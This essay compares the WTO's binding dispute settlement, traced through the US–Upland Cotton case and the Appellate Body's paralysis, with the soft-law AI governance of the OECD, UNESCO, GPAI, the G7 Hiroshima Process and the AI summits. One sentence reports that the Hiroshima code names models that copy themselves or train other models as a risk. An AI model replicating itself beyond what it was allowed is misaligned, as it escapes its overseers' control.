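# Why artificial intelligence has no equivalent of the World Trade Organization, and what stands in its place

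## How the WTO makes rules binding, and which parts AI lacks

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the body in Geneva through which 166 members agree on rules for international trade and settle disputes about them. It began work in 1995. Very few international organisations enforce their rules the way the WTO does. A member that believes another has broken the rules can bring a case, and the accused member cannot refuse to face it. If the complaint succeeds and the loser changes nothing, the members can authorise the winner to retaliate.

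No body open to most of the world's states can make binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI), judge whether a state has broken them and authorise a penalty. Governments have endorsed principles for AI, met at summits and created several new bodies to discuss it, and the European Union (EU) has passed binding law for its own territory. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a useful comparison because its procedures are explicit, but an awkward one because the part of it that made rulings final stopped working in December 2019.

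The gap is partly one of legal form. A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds states. Signing one is usually not enough. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and the treaty enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it. Soft law consists of principles, codes and declarations that governments or firms endorse without any legal obligation, so a government that ignores them may face criticism but not a lawsuit. Ratification decides which rules apply where. In 2023 the neighbours Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire had different versions of the WTO's intellectual property agreement in force, because an amendment applied in Côte d'Ivoire but not in Ghana. *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023), an article on former WTO official Peter Ungphakorn's Trade β Blog, gives this example.

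### The exchange of market access

The WTO grew out of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 governments signed in 1947. Each government promised to keep its tariffs, or taxes on imports, below stated ceilings for listed goods, in return for similar promises from the others. Negotiators call such a promise a concession. The word describes the politics reasonably well, because a government that opens its market to foreign firms upsets some of its own producers and gets access abroad for its exporters in return. Economists find the word odd, since cheaper imports benefit the country that buys them. Members also promised to treat their trading partners equally, so a tariff cut for one applies to all (the "most-favoured-nation" rule).

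Suppose one country caps its tariff on machinery at 10 per cent and a partner caps its tariff on cotton at 5 per cent. If the partner then charges 20 per cent on cotton, the first country can respond by raising its own tariff on machinery. The original deal provides the means of punishment, so enforcing it requires no police force or fines.

The GATT had no reliable way to settle who had broken the agreement. Its panels could write reports, but adopting a report took consensus, so the losing government could block it. The WTO's founders fixed this during the Uruguay Round, the seven years of talks that produced the new organisation. They also made most of the outcome a single package, so a government that wanted the market access also had to accept the new dispute procedure. As the WTO Chairs Programme's *WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism* (2024) explains, members must accept the whole WTO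 agreement, apart from a few "plurilateral" agreements that bind only the members that join them.

### From complaint to retaliation

The procedure has its own text, the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, which is an annex to the founding agreement. The formal decisions belong to the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), in which every member has a seat. A case that runs its full course goes like this:

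1. The complaining government asks for consultations. The other side has 10 days to reply and 30 days to start talking. If 60 days pass without a settlement, the complainant may ask for a panel.
2. The accused government can object to the panel once. When the request comes back at the next DSB meeting, the DSB sets up the panel unless every member present agrees not to. A panel normally has three independent members, and the WTO's Director-General picks them if the parties cannot agree within 20 days. As a general rule it has six months to report.
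3. The DSB adopts the report within 60 days, again unless every member present agrees to reject it or one of the parties appeals.
4. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven people, three of whom hear each case. They consider only points of law and have 60 days, or 90 at the outside. The DSB adopts their report by the same rule.
5. The loser gets a "reasonable period" to comply. If an arbitrator has to set it, the guideline is no more than 15 months. If the parties then disagree about whether the loser has complied, the matter goes back to the original panel where possible.
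6. If time runs out and the parties cannot agree on compensation within 20 days, the winner may ask the DSB for permission to suspend concessions, which usually means charging tariffs above the agreed ceilings. It should start in the sector where the breach occurred, and may move to other sectors or other agreements if that would not be practicable or effective. The amount must match the harm, with arbitrators to settle any argument about it, and the retaliation must stop once the loser complies.

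WTO dispute settlement is compulsory because of its voting rule. Under ordinary consensus, any one member can block a decision. When the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) decides whether to set up a panel, adopt a report or authorize retaliation, it uses "negative consensus", under which the decision passes unless every member present opposes it, including the member that asked for it. Members also promise not to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules and then punish it.

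The WTO lets a member that wins a dispute take back some of the loser's market access, but it collects no fines. How much pressure this puts on the loser depends on how much it values the winner's market.

### Twelve years over cotton

Brazil's complaint about American cotton subsidies, *US–Upland Cotton* (case number DS267), went through all of these steps. According to *Subsidies on Upland Cotton*, a case history from the Office of the US Trade Representative, Brazil asked for consultations on 27 September 2002. The DSB put off Brazil's first request for a panel in February 2003 and set the panel up on 18 March. On 8 September 2004, the panel reported that payments linked to cotton prices had pushed down the world price, harming Brazil. It also found that three American export credit guarantee programmes, which insured loans to foreign buyers of US farm goods, were prohibited subsidies.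 The US appealed but lost on the main points, and the DSB adopted the rulings on 21 March 2005. The process from panel to adoption took two years, against the twelve months that the rules foresee.

Compliance took much longer. The US had until July 2005 to deal with the prohibited subsidies and until September 2005 to deal with the others. It changed its credit guarantees and abolished one cotton programme, "Step 2", in August 2006. Brazil thought this inadequate and asked for permission to impose $3 billion in retaliation, according to the Congressional Research Service. A second panel agreed in December 2007 that the US had failed to comply, and the Appellate Body upheld the main findings in June 2008. On 31 August 2009 arbitrators capped retaliation at $147.3 million a year for the cotton payments, plus a variable amount for the credit guarantees. The DSB authorised retaliation on 19 November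 2009, a little over seven years after the complaint. Brazil put the total for 2010 at $829.3 million.

Higher tariffs on American goods would have raised costs for Brazilian manufacturers and consumers, and Brazil argued that this would hurt it more than it hurt American exporters. The arbitrators therefore let Brazil suspend obligations on services and intellectual property, including the protection of American patents and copyrights, once retaliation passed a certain threshold. This seems to have worried the US government. The new tariffs were due to take effect on 7 April 2010, but the two governments reached an understanding on 1 April, and Brazil never imposed them.

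Under the 2010 deal the US agreed to pay $147.3 million a year, the same sum as the fixed part of the award, into a fund for Brazil's cotton sector. It had paid about $496 million when it stopped in October 2013. In effect, the payments allowed it to keep supporting American cotton growers. The final settlement, USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute* (2014), added a last payment of $300 million. In return Brazil gave up retaliation and agreed not to bring a new case against American cotton support before the end of September 2018. The two governments closed the dispute on 16 October 2014.

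Whether Brazil won is a matter of opinion. In AgriBusiness Global's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute*, the US agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, said the agreement removed the threat of tariffs worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), an American research and advocacy group, called the deal Brazil's "unconditional surrender". The Congressional Research Service links the case to real changes in US law. The 2014 farm act removed cotton from the price and income support that other crops kept, and gave growers an insurance scheme instead. By threatening retaliation, Brazil got roughly $800 million and some reform from the world's largest economy, a good deal more than a declaration would have achieved, but it took twelve years and the settlement leaves open whether the US ever complied. Cotton was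 probably a hard case, as the WTO Chairs Programme describes compliance in decided disputes as generally high.

### An appeals body without members

The DSB appoints Appellate Body members by ordinary consensus, not negative consensus, so a single objection can keep a seat empty. The US has blocked new appointments since 2017, under presidents of both parties, and the body shrank as its members' four-year terms ran out. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving the body without the three members it needs to hear an appeal. All seven seats were vacant in April 2026, according to *WTO* (Kanth, 2026), a dispatch for the campaigning group Third World Network.

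The US objects that the Appellate Body made law instead of applying it. This objection has a basis in the WTO's own procedure, under which rulings "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations. The US says it has identified 56 examples of such overreach between 2000 and 2019. The cotton ruling is among the decisions it resents, according to *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*, a report by the American farm broadcaster RFD-TV. Most members reply that they also have a duty to fill vacancies as they arise, and that wanting reform does not suspend that duty. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the US again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

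Losing governments can still appeal to the Appellate Body even though it has no members. Once a party appeals, the DSB may not consider the panel's report until the appeal is over. Because nobody can hear the appeal, it never ends and the report stays unadopted. The loser then has no duty to comply, no compliance period begins, and the winner has no grounds to request retaliation. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". It gives the losing side back the veto it had under the GATT.

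The US appealed a panel report on its tax credits in early 2026, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, a WTO news item that the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics reposted. But critics of the American blockade appeal too. In November 2025 the EU decided to appeal a panel ruling in Indonesia's favour, the Third World Network reported.

Brazil and the US are now in dispute again. At the November 2026 meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on most of its products. The US objected, which the rules allow it to do once, so Brazil will get its panel if it asks again. If Brazil then wins, the US can appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. The dispute would then stop at step four of the process that led to the cotton payments.

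### The partial repair and the stalled reform

In 2020 a group of WTO members created a substitute for the missing appeal, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The WTO's dispute rules already allowed two governments to agree on arbitration, and MPIA participants promise to use it for appeals in disputes with each other. Arbitrators from a pool of ten hear the case, their award binds the parties, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 WTO members covering 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and Brazil all take part, and the EU and China have used it in a dispute over the enforcement of intellectual property rights. A Brazilian complaint against China can therefore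 still end in a final ruling, but the US, which does not take part, can block a final ruling against it by appealing.

The penalty stage still works when the losing country lets a ruling stand. WTO members have authorised the EU to retaliate against the US over duties on Spanish olives, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*.

A fix that covers all WTO members looks distant. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), ministers agreed in June 2022 to have dispute settlement working again by 2024, members missed that deadline, and a day of talks on wider reform at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced nothing of substance. In September 2026 delegates decided that they first needed to relearn how the system had worked and what they had already discussed. Their October session considered, among other things, making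 panel reports final, which would prevent appeals into the void by removing the right to appeal.

Talks on everything else follow four tracks, which cover decision-making, development, fair competition, and foundational issues such as non-discrimination. Ungphakorn, in Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026), finds plenty of activity but doubts that members can resolve much. The WTO's General Council will review progress in late December 2026, and the target for some kind of outcome is the next ministerial conference, in 2028.

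Making new rules is nearly as hard as enforcing old ones. All 166 members rarely agree, so some have negotiated plurilateral agreements among themselves, but adding one of these to the WTO's rulebook also takes consensus. According to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026), an investment agreement with 131 participants, 79 per cent of the membership, has failed to win that consensus twelve times, at least once because of India alone.

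The WTO still functions, as the Canadian trade scholar Robert Wolfe argues in Trade β Blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed* (2026). Panels still hear cases. Members sent in 6,468 notifications of new or changed trade measures in 2025, and WTO committees discuss them. The WTO's secretariat estimates that 72 per cent of world trade in goods still takes place on most-favoured-nation terms. That share is weaker evidence than it looks, since governments may keep equal tariffs out of habit or self-interest, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse. AI should therefore be compared with a damaged WTO, in which monitoring works, disputes can be judged up to the point of appeal, and both penalties and new rules depend on which governments are willing to accept them.

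### Five functions

A similar body for AI would need to make rules, monitor compliance, judge and penalise breaches, and give states a reason to join. That last requirement is easy to overlook because trade naturally gives states a reason to join the WTO. Brazil could threaten the US only because American firms wanted to sell in Brazil and Brazil had promised to let them. Without a similar exchange, an AI tribunal could rule against a state but would have no benefit to withdraw.

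| Function | How the WTO performs it | What AI has in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Treaties that members ratify, with new ones subject to consensus | Outside EU law there is one general AI treaty, from the Council of Europe, which still awaits ratifications, and a large body of soft law. |
| Monitoring | Notifications, which committees of members review | Some firms and governments report on themselves voluntarily, and no international inspector can check what they report. |
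| Judging | Compulsory panels, with an appeal stage that works only among MPIA participants | No worldwide tribunal hears complaints about AI as such, although WTO panels can hear those that concern trade in AI products. |
| Penalising | Permission to withdraw concessions, once the DSB has adopted a ruling | No international body can authorise a penalty for breaking an AI rule, so states that want to impose one act under their own laws. |
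| Giving states a reason to join | Access to other members' markets | No worldwide AI agreement offers a benefit of comparable value that a state would lose by staying out or by cheating. |

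## 2018 to 2022: shared principles and the first case for a world AI body

Governments began with non-binding principles. The first came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies. On 22 May 2019 ministers adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a year after an OECD committee had agreed to convene an expert group on the subject.

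The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who develops or runs AI systems. The systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, and be transparent, safe and secure, and their makers and operators should be accountable for how they work. It also recommends that governments fund research, build up data and computing infrastructure, adapt their regulation, train workers and cooperate with each other. The wording leaves much open to interpretation. AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, but the text does not define the term. When ministers revised the Recommendation in May 2024, they added that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", to let people override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

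The OECD Council could have adopted a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. It instead adopted a Recommendation, which carries a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it. Non-members may also adhere. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and four others had done so by the end of 2023, and by May 2024 there were 47 adherents, including the EU, according to the OECD (2024).

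Twice a year the OECD invites officials in some 70 jurisdictions to complete a survey of their AI policies. The OECD (2024) reported to its Council that it had found 41 national AI strategies among the 46 countries that then adhered to its AI principles, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. This is weak evidence that the principles changed anything, because governments had many other reasons to write AI strategies and they choose what to report in the survey. The spread of the OECD's vocabulary is better evidence. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which are both binding, take their definition of an "AI system" from the OECD's non-binding one.

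Some adherents told the OECD that they struggled to turn such general principles into practical measures. Some wanted a mechanism for monitoring progress, and several thought that regulation was also needed. These findings come from a questionnaire in which only seventeen respondents answered the question about the opportunities of advanced AI, and only seven answered the one about risks. The next report to the Council is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and later reports are due at least every ten years. A government that ignores the Recommendation faces no complaint procedure or penalty.

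### From the G20 to UNESCO

The G20, a group of the largest economies that includes China, India and Russia, adopted its own version 18 days later. At a meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, the G20 (2019) ministers for trade and the digital economy attached principles "drawn from" the OECD text and described them as non-binding. In the annex, the G20 "supports" the principles, which mostly concern what developers and users of AI should do. It only "takes note of" the recommendations for governments, which in diplomatic language falls short of endorsing them.

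A year later, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, G20 digital ministers supported both parts, and each promised to advance them "in accordance with national priorities", according to Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. As follow-up, they noted a list of example national policies. The G20 has no permanent secretariat to check on members, so a member that does nothing risks little more than being left off such a list.

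The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) grew out of a more ambitious proposal by France and Canada in 2018 for an International Panel on AI. The US vetoed the panel in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, and the negotiations moved to the OECD, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp recount in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). The EU and fourteen countries, including the US, founded GPAI in June 2020. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out four topics for its experts: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. GPAI made no rules of its own and relied on the OECD's.

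In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the current membership terms. A new member must adhere to the Recommendation, actively promote responsible AI, have experts to nominate and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members must also agree by consensus to admit it. Members are supposed to keep meeting these conditions, but the conditions include no duty to report on national policy and no procedure for deciding that a member has fallen short.

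UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had a much wider membership. In November 2019 its General Conference asked for a standard on the ethics of AI "in the form of a recommendation", which settled the legal form before drafting began. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* explains that a recommendation sets out norms and "invites" member states to take any necessary steps. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), 102 member states took part in the negotiations. The US, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, attended as an observer.

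UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by acclamation that November. It covers eleven policy areas, from data and education to gender and the environment, and advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021) notes that China accepted this. It probably helped that no other state could bring a case against China for ignoring the advice.

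The text has a chapter on monitoring, and UNESCO's head, Audrey Azoulay, said states would be asked to report regularly. UNESCO also offers governments a "readiness assessment" of how prepared they are to apply the Recommendation, and a method for assessing the ethical effects of AI systems. None of these measures leads to a ruling. According to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), when journalists raised the text's non-binding status in 2021, UNESCO officials answered that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction.

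### Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal

Before any of these texts existed, the legal scholar Erdélyi and the computer scientist Goldsmith (2018) had worked out why states would probably start this way. Their paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a new intergovernmental body, the International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO). Chidambaram (2017), in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, had already called for a regulator covering every application of AI, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith asked how binding such a body could be.

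They borrowed a definition from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who call law "hard" when it is precise, creates a legal obligation and gives a third party the authority to interpret and apply it. Law that is weaker on any of the three is softer. WTO tariff ceilings are strong on all three, at least while a panel's ruling can become final. The AI principles of 2019 to 2021 are vague and voluntary, and nobody has the authority to interpret them for a state that disagrees.

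Erdélyi and Goldsmith then examined six trade-offs between hard and soft arrangements. Several considerations favoured hard law. Weaker countries would struggle to detect violations, states would be tempted to cheat because AI shifts power between them, and one country's AI policy affects others. Erdélyi and Goldsmith found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a body able to legislate, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit AI better in the long run.

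But they considered such a body "off the table" for the time being. Military AI touches national security, where governments are least willing to hand over decisions, and states tend to guard information about powerful technologies. Nobody could foresee how AI would develop, and the powerful states would probably want different things. A treaty would also take a long time to negotiate, and unregulated applications would spread in the meantime. They therefore proposed that the IAIO begin as an informal forum issuing guidelines and standards, and gain stronger powers if states came to agree on what they wanted from it. They also wanted it set up quickly, before governments adopted diverging national policies that would be politically difficult to undo.

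They cited as a precedent the way the GATT gradually became the WTO. The comparison seems weak, because the IAIO would have had much further to go. GATT members had binding tariff promises to enforce from the beginning, whereas the IAIO would have started with no binding promises and nothing to exchange.

Others thought the whole idea was mistaken. *Calls for Global Governance of AI Miss the Mark* (2018), from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued that countries gain influence over AI by leading in research and adoption, and lose it by racing to regulate. On this view, the EU would help consumers more by funding research into explainable algorithms than by restricting algorithms that firms cannot easily explain. This is a plausible account of who has influence, but it is less useful to a country with little or no AI industry.

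In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a revised version of the paper, Erdélyi and Goldsmith changed their proposal. They judged that creating another institution would be counterproductive as long as an existing one could do the job. They considered the OECD's new AI Policy Observatory, UNESCO, GPAI and a roundtable hosted in Dubai. The OECD had a record of setting standards but would need a way to represent non-member countries. UNESCO was already global, though its AI mandate looked narrower. They made no final choice among the four.

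### Six criteria for centralising

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, researchers at Oxford, Copenhagen and Cambridge, asked whether one central institution was a good idea at all, rather than assessing particular proposals. They defined centralisation as the degree to which a single global body coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. They drew on the history of other international regimes, mainly those for trade and the environment.

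| Criterion | Which way it cuts | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For centralising | Fear of clashing with WTO rules led negotiators of environmental treaties to avoid trade measures. |
| Efficiency and participation | For centralising | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements multiplied the cost of travel, reporting and staff. |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | Tariff talks among 19 countries took 8 months in 1947. The Uruguay Round took 91 months with 125 parties. |
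| Breadth versus depth | Against | Negotiators watered down the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the US could join without Senate approval. |
| Forum shopping (choosing the venue that suits you) | Depends on design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from UN bodies to the WTO over poorer countries' protests, but campaigners against landmines won a ban by leaving a stalled forum. |
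| Policy coordination | Depends on design | The GATT and many other trade agreements did coalesce into the WTO, after decades. |

Cihon and colleagues used "brittleness" to mean that the features which make an institution stable can also stop it adapting, a serious defect in a field that changes as fast as AI. A single body is also easier for an interest group to capture than several. But a fragmented system gives powerful governments and firms a different advantage, because only they can afford to send people to every meeting. Cihon and colleagues worried most about a public failure. A flagship AI institution that collapsed could discredit better proposals that came later, and one that survived without achieving much could obstruct them.

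The trade-off between breadth and depth is probably the hardest problem on the list. Cihon and colleagues thought a central body would probably have to choose between strict rules for a few members and weak rules for many. Separate treaties on different topics might avoid this problem, because a powerful state that refuses a comprehensive treaty on military AI might still accept one on, say, testing standards.

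The authors did not take a side. They concluded that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and recommended watching whether the various bodies contradicted each other, whether they coordinated, and whether they filled gaps without being told to. They also allowed that the real obstacle might be geopolitical, in which case a new institution would just add complexity.

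### How the predictions have fared

Fragmentation has persisted, as Cihon and colleagues expected. In 2023 the G7 added its own Hiroshima Process for advanced AI, and a new round of proposals for world bodies began but did not produce a single authority. National policies also diverged, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith had feared. By mid-2024 the EU had enacted a broad AI law, the US was reluctant to do anything that might weaken its firms' lead, and China and India were following their own agendas, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024).

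The efficiency argument has also held up. The OECD's stated reasons for absorbing GPAI included "reducing costs and duplication", roughly the problem Cihon and colleagues had warned about. The merger also suggests that a fragmented system can consolidate on its own, in this case in four years instead of decades. But this was an easy case, because the OECD already ran GPAI's secretariat and only six of the 44 countries involved were outside the OECD. The merged partnership hoped to attract low- and middle-income countries in particular. By mid-2026 it had 46 member countries, and the two additions were Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income countries.

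International organisations have coordinated better than they have filled gaps. The OECD and seven other intergovernmental organisations run a coalition to keep their AI work compatible, and the borrowing of the OECD's definition of AI is another sign of coordination. But the OECD, the G20, GPAI and UNESCO all worked on principles, research or advice, and none of them took on judging or penalising.

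The trade-off between breadth and depth explains UNESCO's text quite well. The text required so little of states that 193 of them could agree to it. The trade-off explains the OECD's text less well. A smaller, more like-minded group should have found stricter rules easier to accept, but OECD members chose a Recommendation when they could have adopted a binding Decision. A small membership may be necessary for strict rules on AI, but it was clearly not enough to produce them.

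The warning about brittleness can't be tested on AI because no central AI institution exists, but the WTO offers some evidence for it. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019, two months before Cihon and colleagues presented their paper, which used the WTO as its main example of what centralised power can achieve.

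## 2023 to 2026: what G7 statements and AI summits promised and delivered

The OECD principles had covered all kinds of AI, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments' concern narrowed in 2023 to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They addressed it mostly through communiqués, the agreed statements that leaders or ministers issue at the end of a summit. Like the OECD principles, communiqués are soft law.

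### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. In October its leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Ministers completed the package in December with principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses AI.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Developers should look for and reduce risks before and after release, publish what their models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy). They should also label AI-generated content where technically feasible. The risks include help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves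 or train other models. The G7 included self-replicating AI in an official text less than a year after ChatGPT came out, which is quick for diplomacy.

The G7 code commits firms to much less than its list suggests. The G7 offers it as "voluntary guidance" and "encourage[s]" firms to set up ways of assessing themselves. Where the text uses the stronger word "commit", developers commit "to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", so each firm decides how much attention is appropriate. The word "must" appears only once, in a sentence on states' duty to abide by their existing human rights obligations. A WTO panel can determine whether a country has exceeded a tariff ceiling, but it is hard to see how any panel could determine whether a firm has devoted too little attention to a risk.

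The G7 asked firms to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and promised to devise ways to monitor it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, called the package a promising signal of international alignment. That seems fair for 2023, when the G7 members could at least agree on one list of dangers.

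### Who reports and who checks

The G7 gave the monitoring job to the OECD. Ministers asked for a mechanism in March 2024, and the OECD tested one that summer and opened the Hiroshima reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer 39 questions in seven sections, including how they identify risks, who is responsible for managing them, and how users can tell that content came from an AI system. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Only organisations from OECD countries, GPAI members and other adherents to the OECD Recommendation may take part, which excludes developers based in China.

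OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links open. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Participants get their name and logo on an OECD web page, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD can remove an organisation from the page if the organisation stops reporting, knowingly gives false information or acts out of line with its own report. But since nobody checks the substance, the OECD would probably have to learn of a breach from a journalist or a whistleblower.

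*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is the most thorough outside study of the first round. It draws on the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, a survey with 110 responses, and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and nine came from Japan and seven from the US. Thirteen described company-wide practice, one focused on particular models, and the other ten mixed the two, so a reader comparing two firms may find that their reports cover different things.

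Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general and hard to verify, partly because many of the questions asked whether a firm did something but not how. Firms described their red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave before outsiders do) but rarely gave error rates or test results. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Writing the reports did help some firms work out who was responsible for what and where their policies had gaps. But participants objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring the reports.

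The OECD (2025) was more positive, concluding from the first reports that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the OECD relied on the firms' own answers and had not checked them.

The OECD launched a revised version of the framework on 28 May 2026, with a simpler format and separate questions for firms that build models and firms that only use them. More than 50 organisations have promised to report, according to the OECD (2026), including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School. This makes the framework broader but does little for anyone worried about frontier models, because few companies build them and the difficulty was always in checking what those companies said.

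### From Kananaskis to Évian

G7 leaders kept talking about AI, though less and less about its dangers. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, they failed to agree on a final communiqué but agreed on a statement, "AI for Prosperity". The IAI (2025), an Italian foreign policy institute, calls this a "digital exception" to the group's quarrels. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) counts almost half of the leaders' commitments there as digital. The leaders promised, among other things, to keep investing in programmes that help small firms adopt AI.

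The 2026 summit took place at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Three weeks earlier, on 29 May, the G7 (2026) digital ministers had commended the revised reporting framework. The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process at all in their own texts, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, pointed out. Their paragraph on frontier AI is in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), and contains three instructions:

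- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks".
- A group of cybersecurity experts should, "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices".
- The leaders "encourage further dialogue" between cybersecurity agencies and other G7 groups.

All three are addressed to the governments' own officials or agencies. None has a deadline, and an official could reasonably claim to have complied after holding one meeting.

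Bitter, who writes for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, is more generous and thinks the summit's substance made up for its smaller share of digital commitments. For the first time, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the leaders. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The subject was urgent because on 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. The order immediately affected users in every G7 country, whereas the leaders' joint statement five days later imposed no requirements on developers.

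### Four summits and their signatories

The G7 has no Chinese member. The British government started a separate series of AI summits in 2023 and invited China to the first.

| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | Who stayed out | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | To recognise the risks of frontier AI and cooperate on research into them |
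| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU, then ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China, from both texts | To build a network of safety institutes and work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The US and the UK | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | None of the leading AI powers | To cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI |

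At the Bletchley summit, four major developers also made a side agreement to let governments examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico story that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. Testing later spread through agreements that the American institute made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report. These agreements continue the summit's idea, but they are voluntary deals between one government and individual firms and give no rights to anyone outside the US.

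At Seoul the ministers took on the more precise task of working with companies and researchers to identify the level at which the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The full texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). This wording commits nobody to a threshold, or even to a proposal. Agreed thresholds would have mattered a good deal, since a rule against dangerous models needs some definition of "dangerous", but the Paris summit produced none.

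Four months before the Paris summit, Csernatoni (2024) complained of "summit pageantry" in *The AI Governance Arms Race* and expected the French hosts to play down safety in favour of economic growth, which they did. The US and the UK then refused to sign even the softer text, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation, while the British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

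The US did endorse the New Delhi declaration a year later. It is hard to say whether Washington had changed its position or the text was simply one that nobody could object to. India had renamed the event the "AI Impact Summit", and its theme had largely shifted from safety to access to AI. Meanwhile, the OECD's head, Mathias Cormann, told the summit that the AI incidents and hazards reported in the media had risen from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann*. Part of that rise must come from greater use of AI and greater press interest in it.

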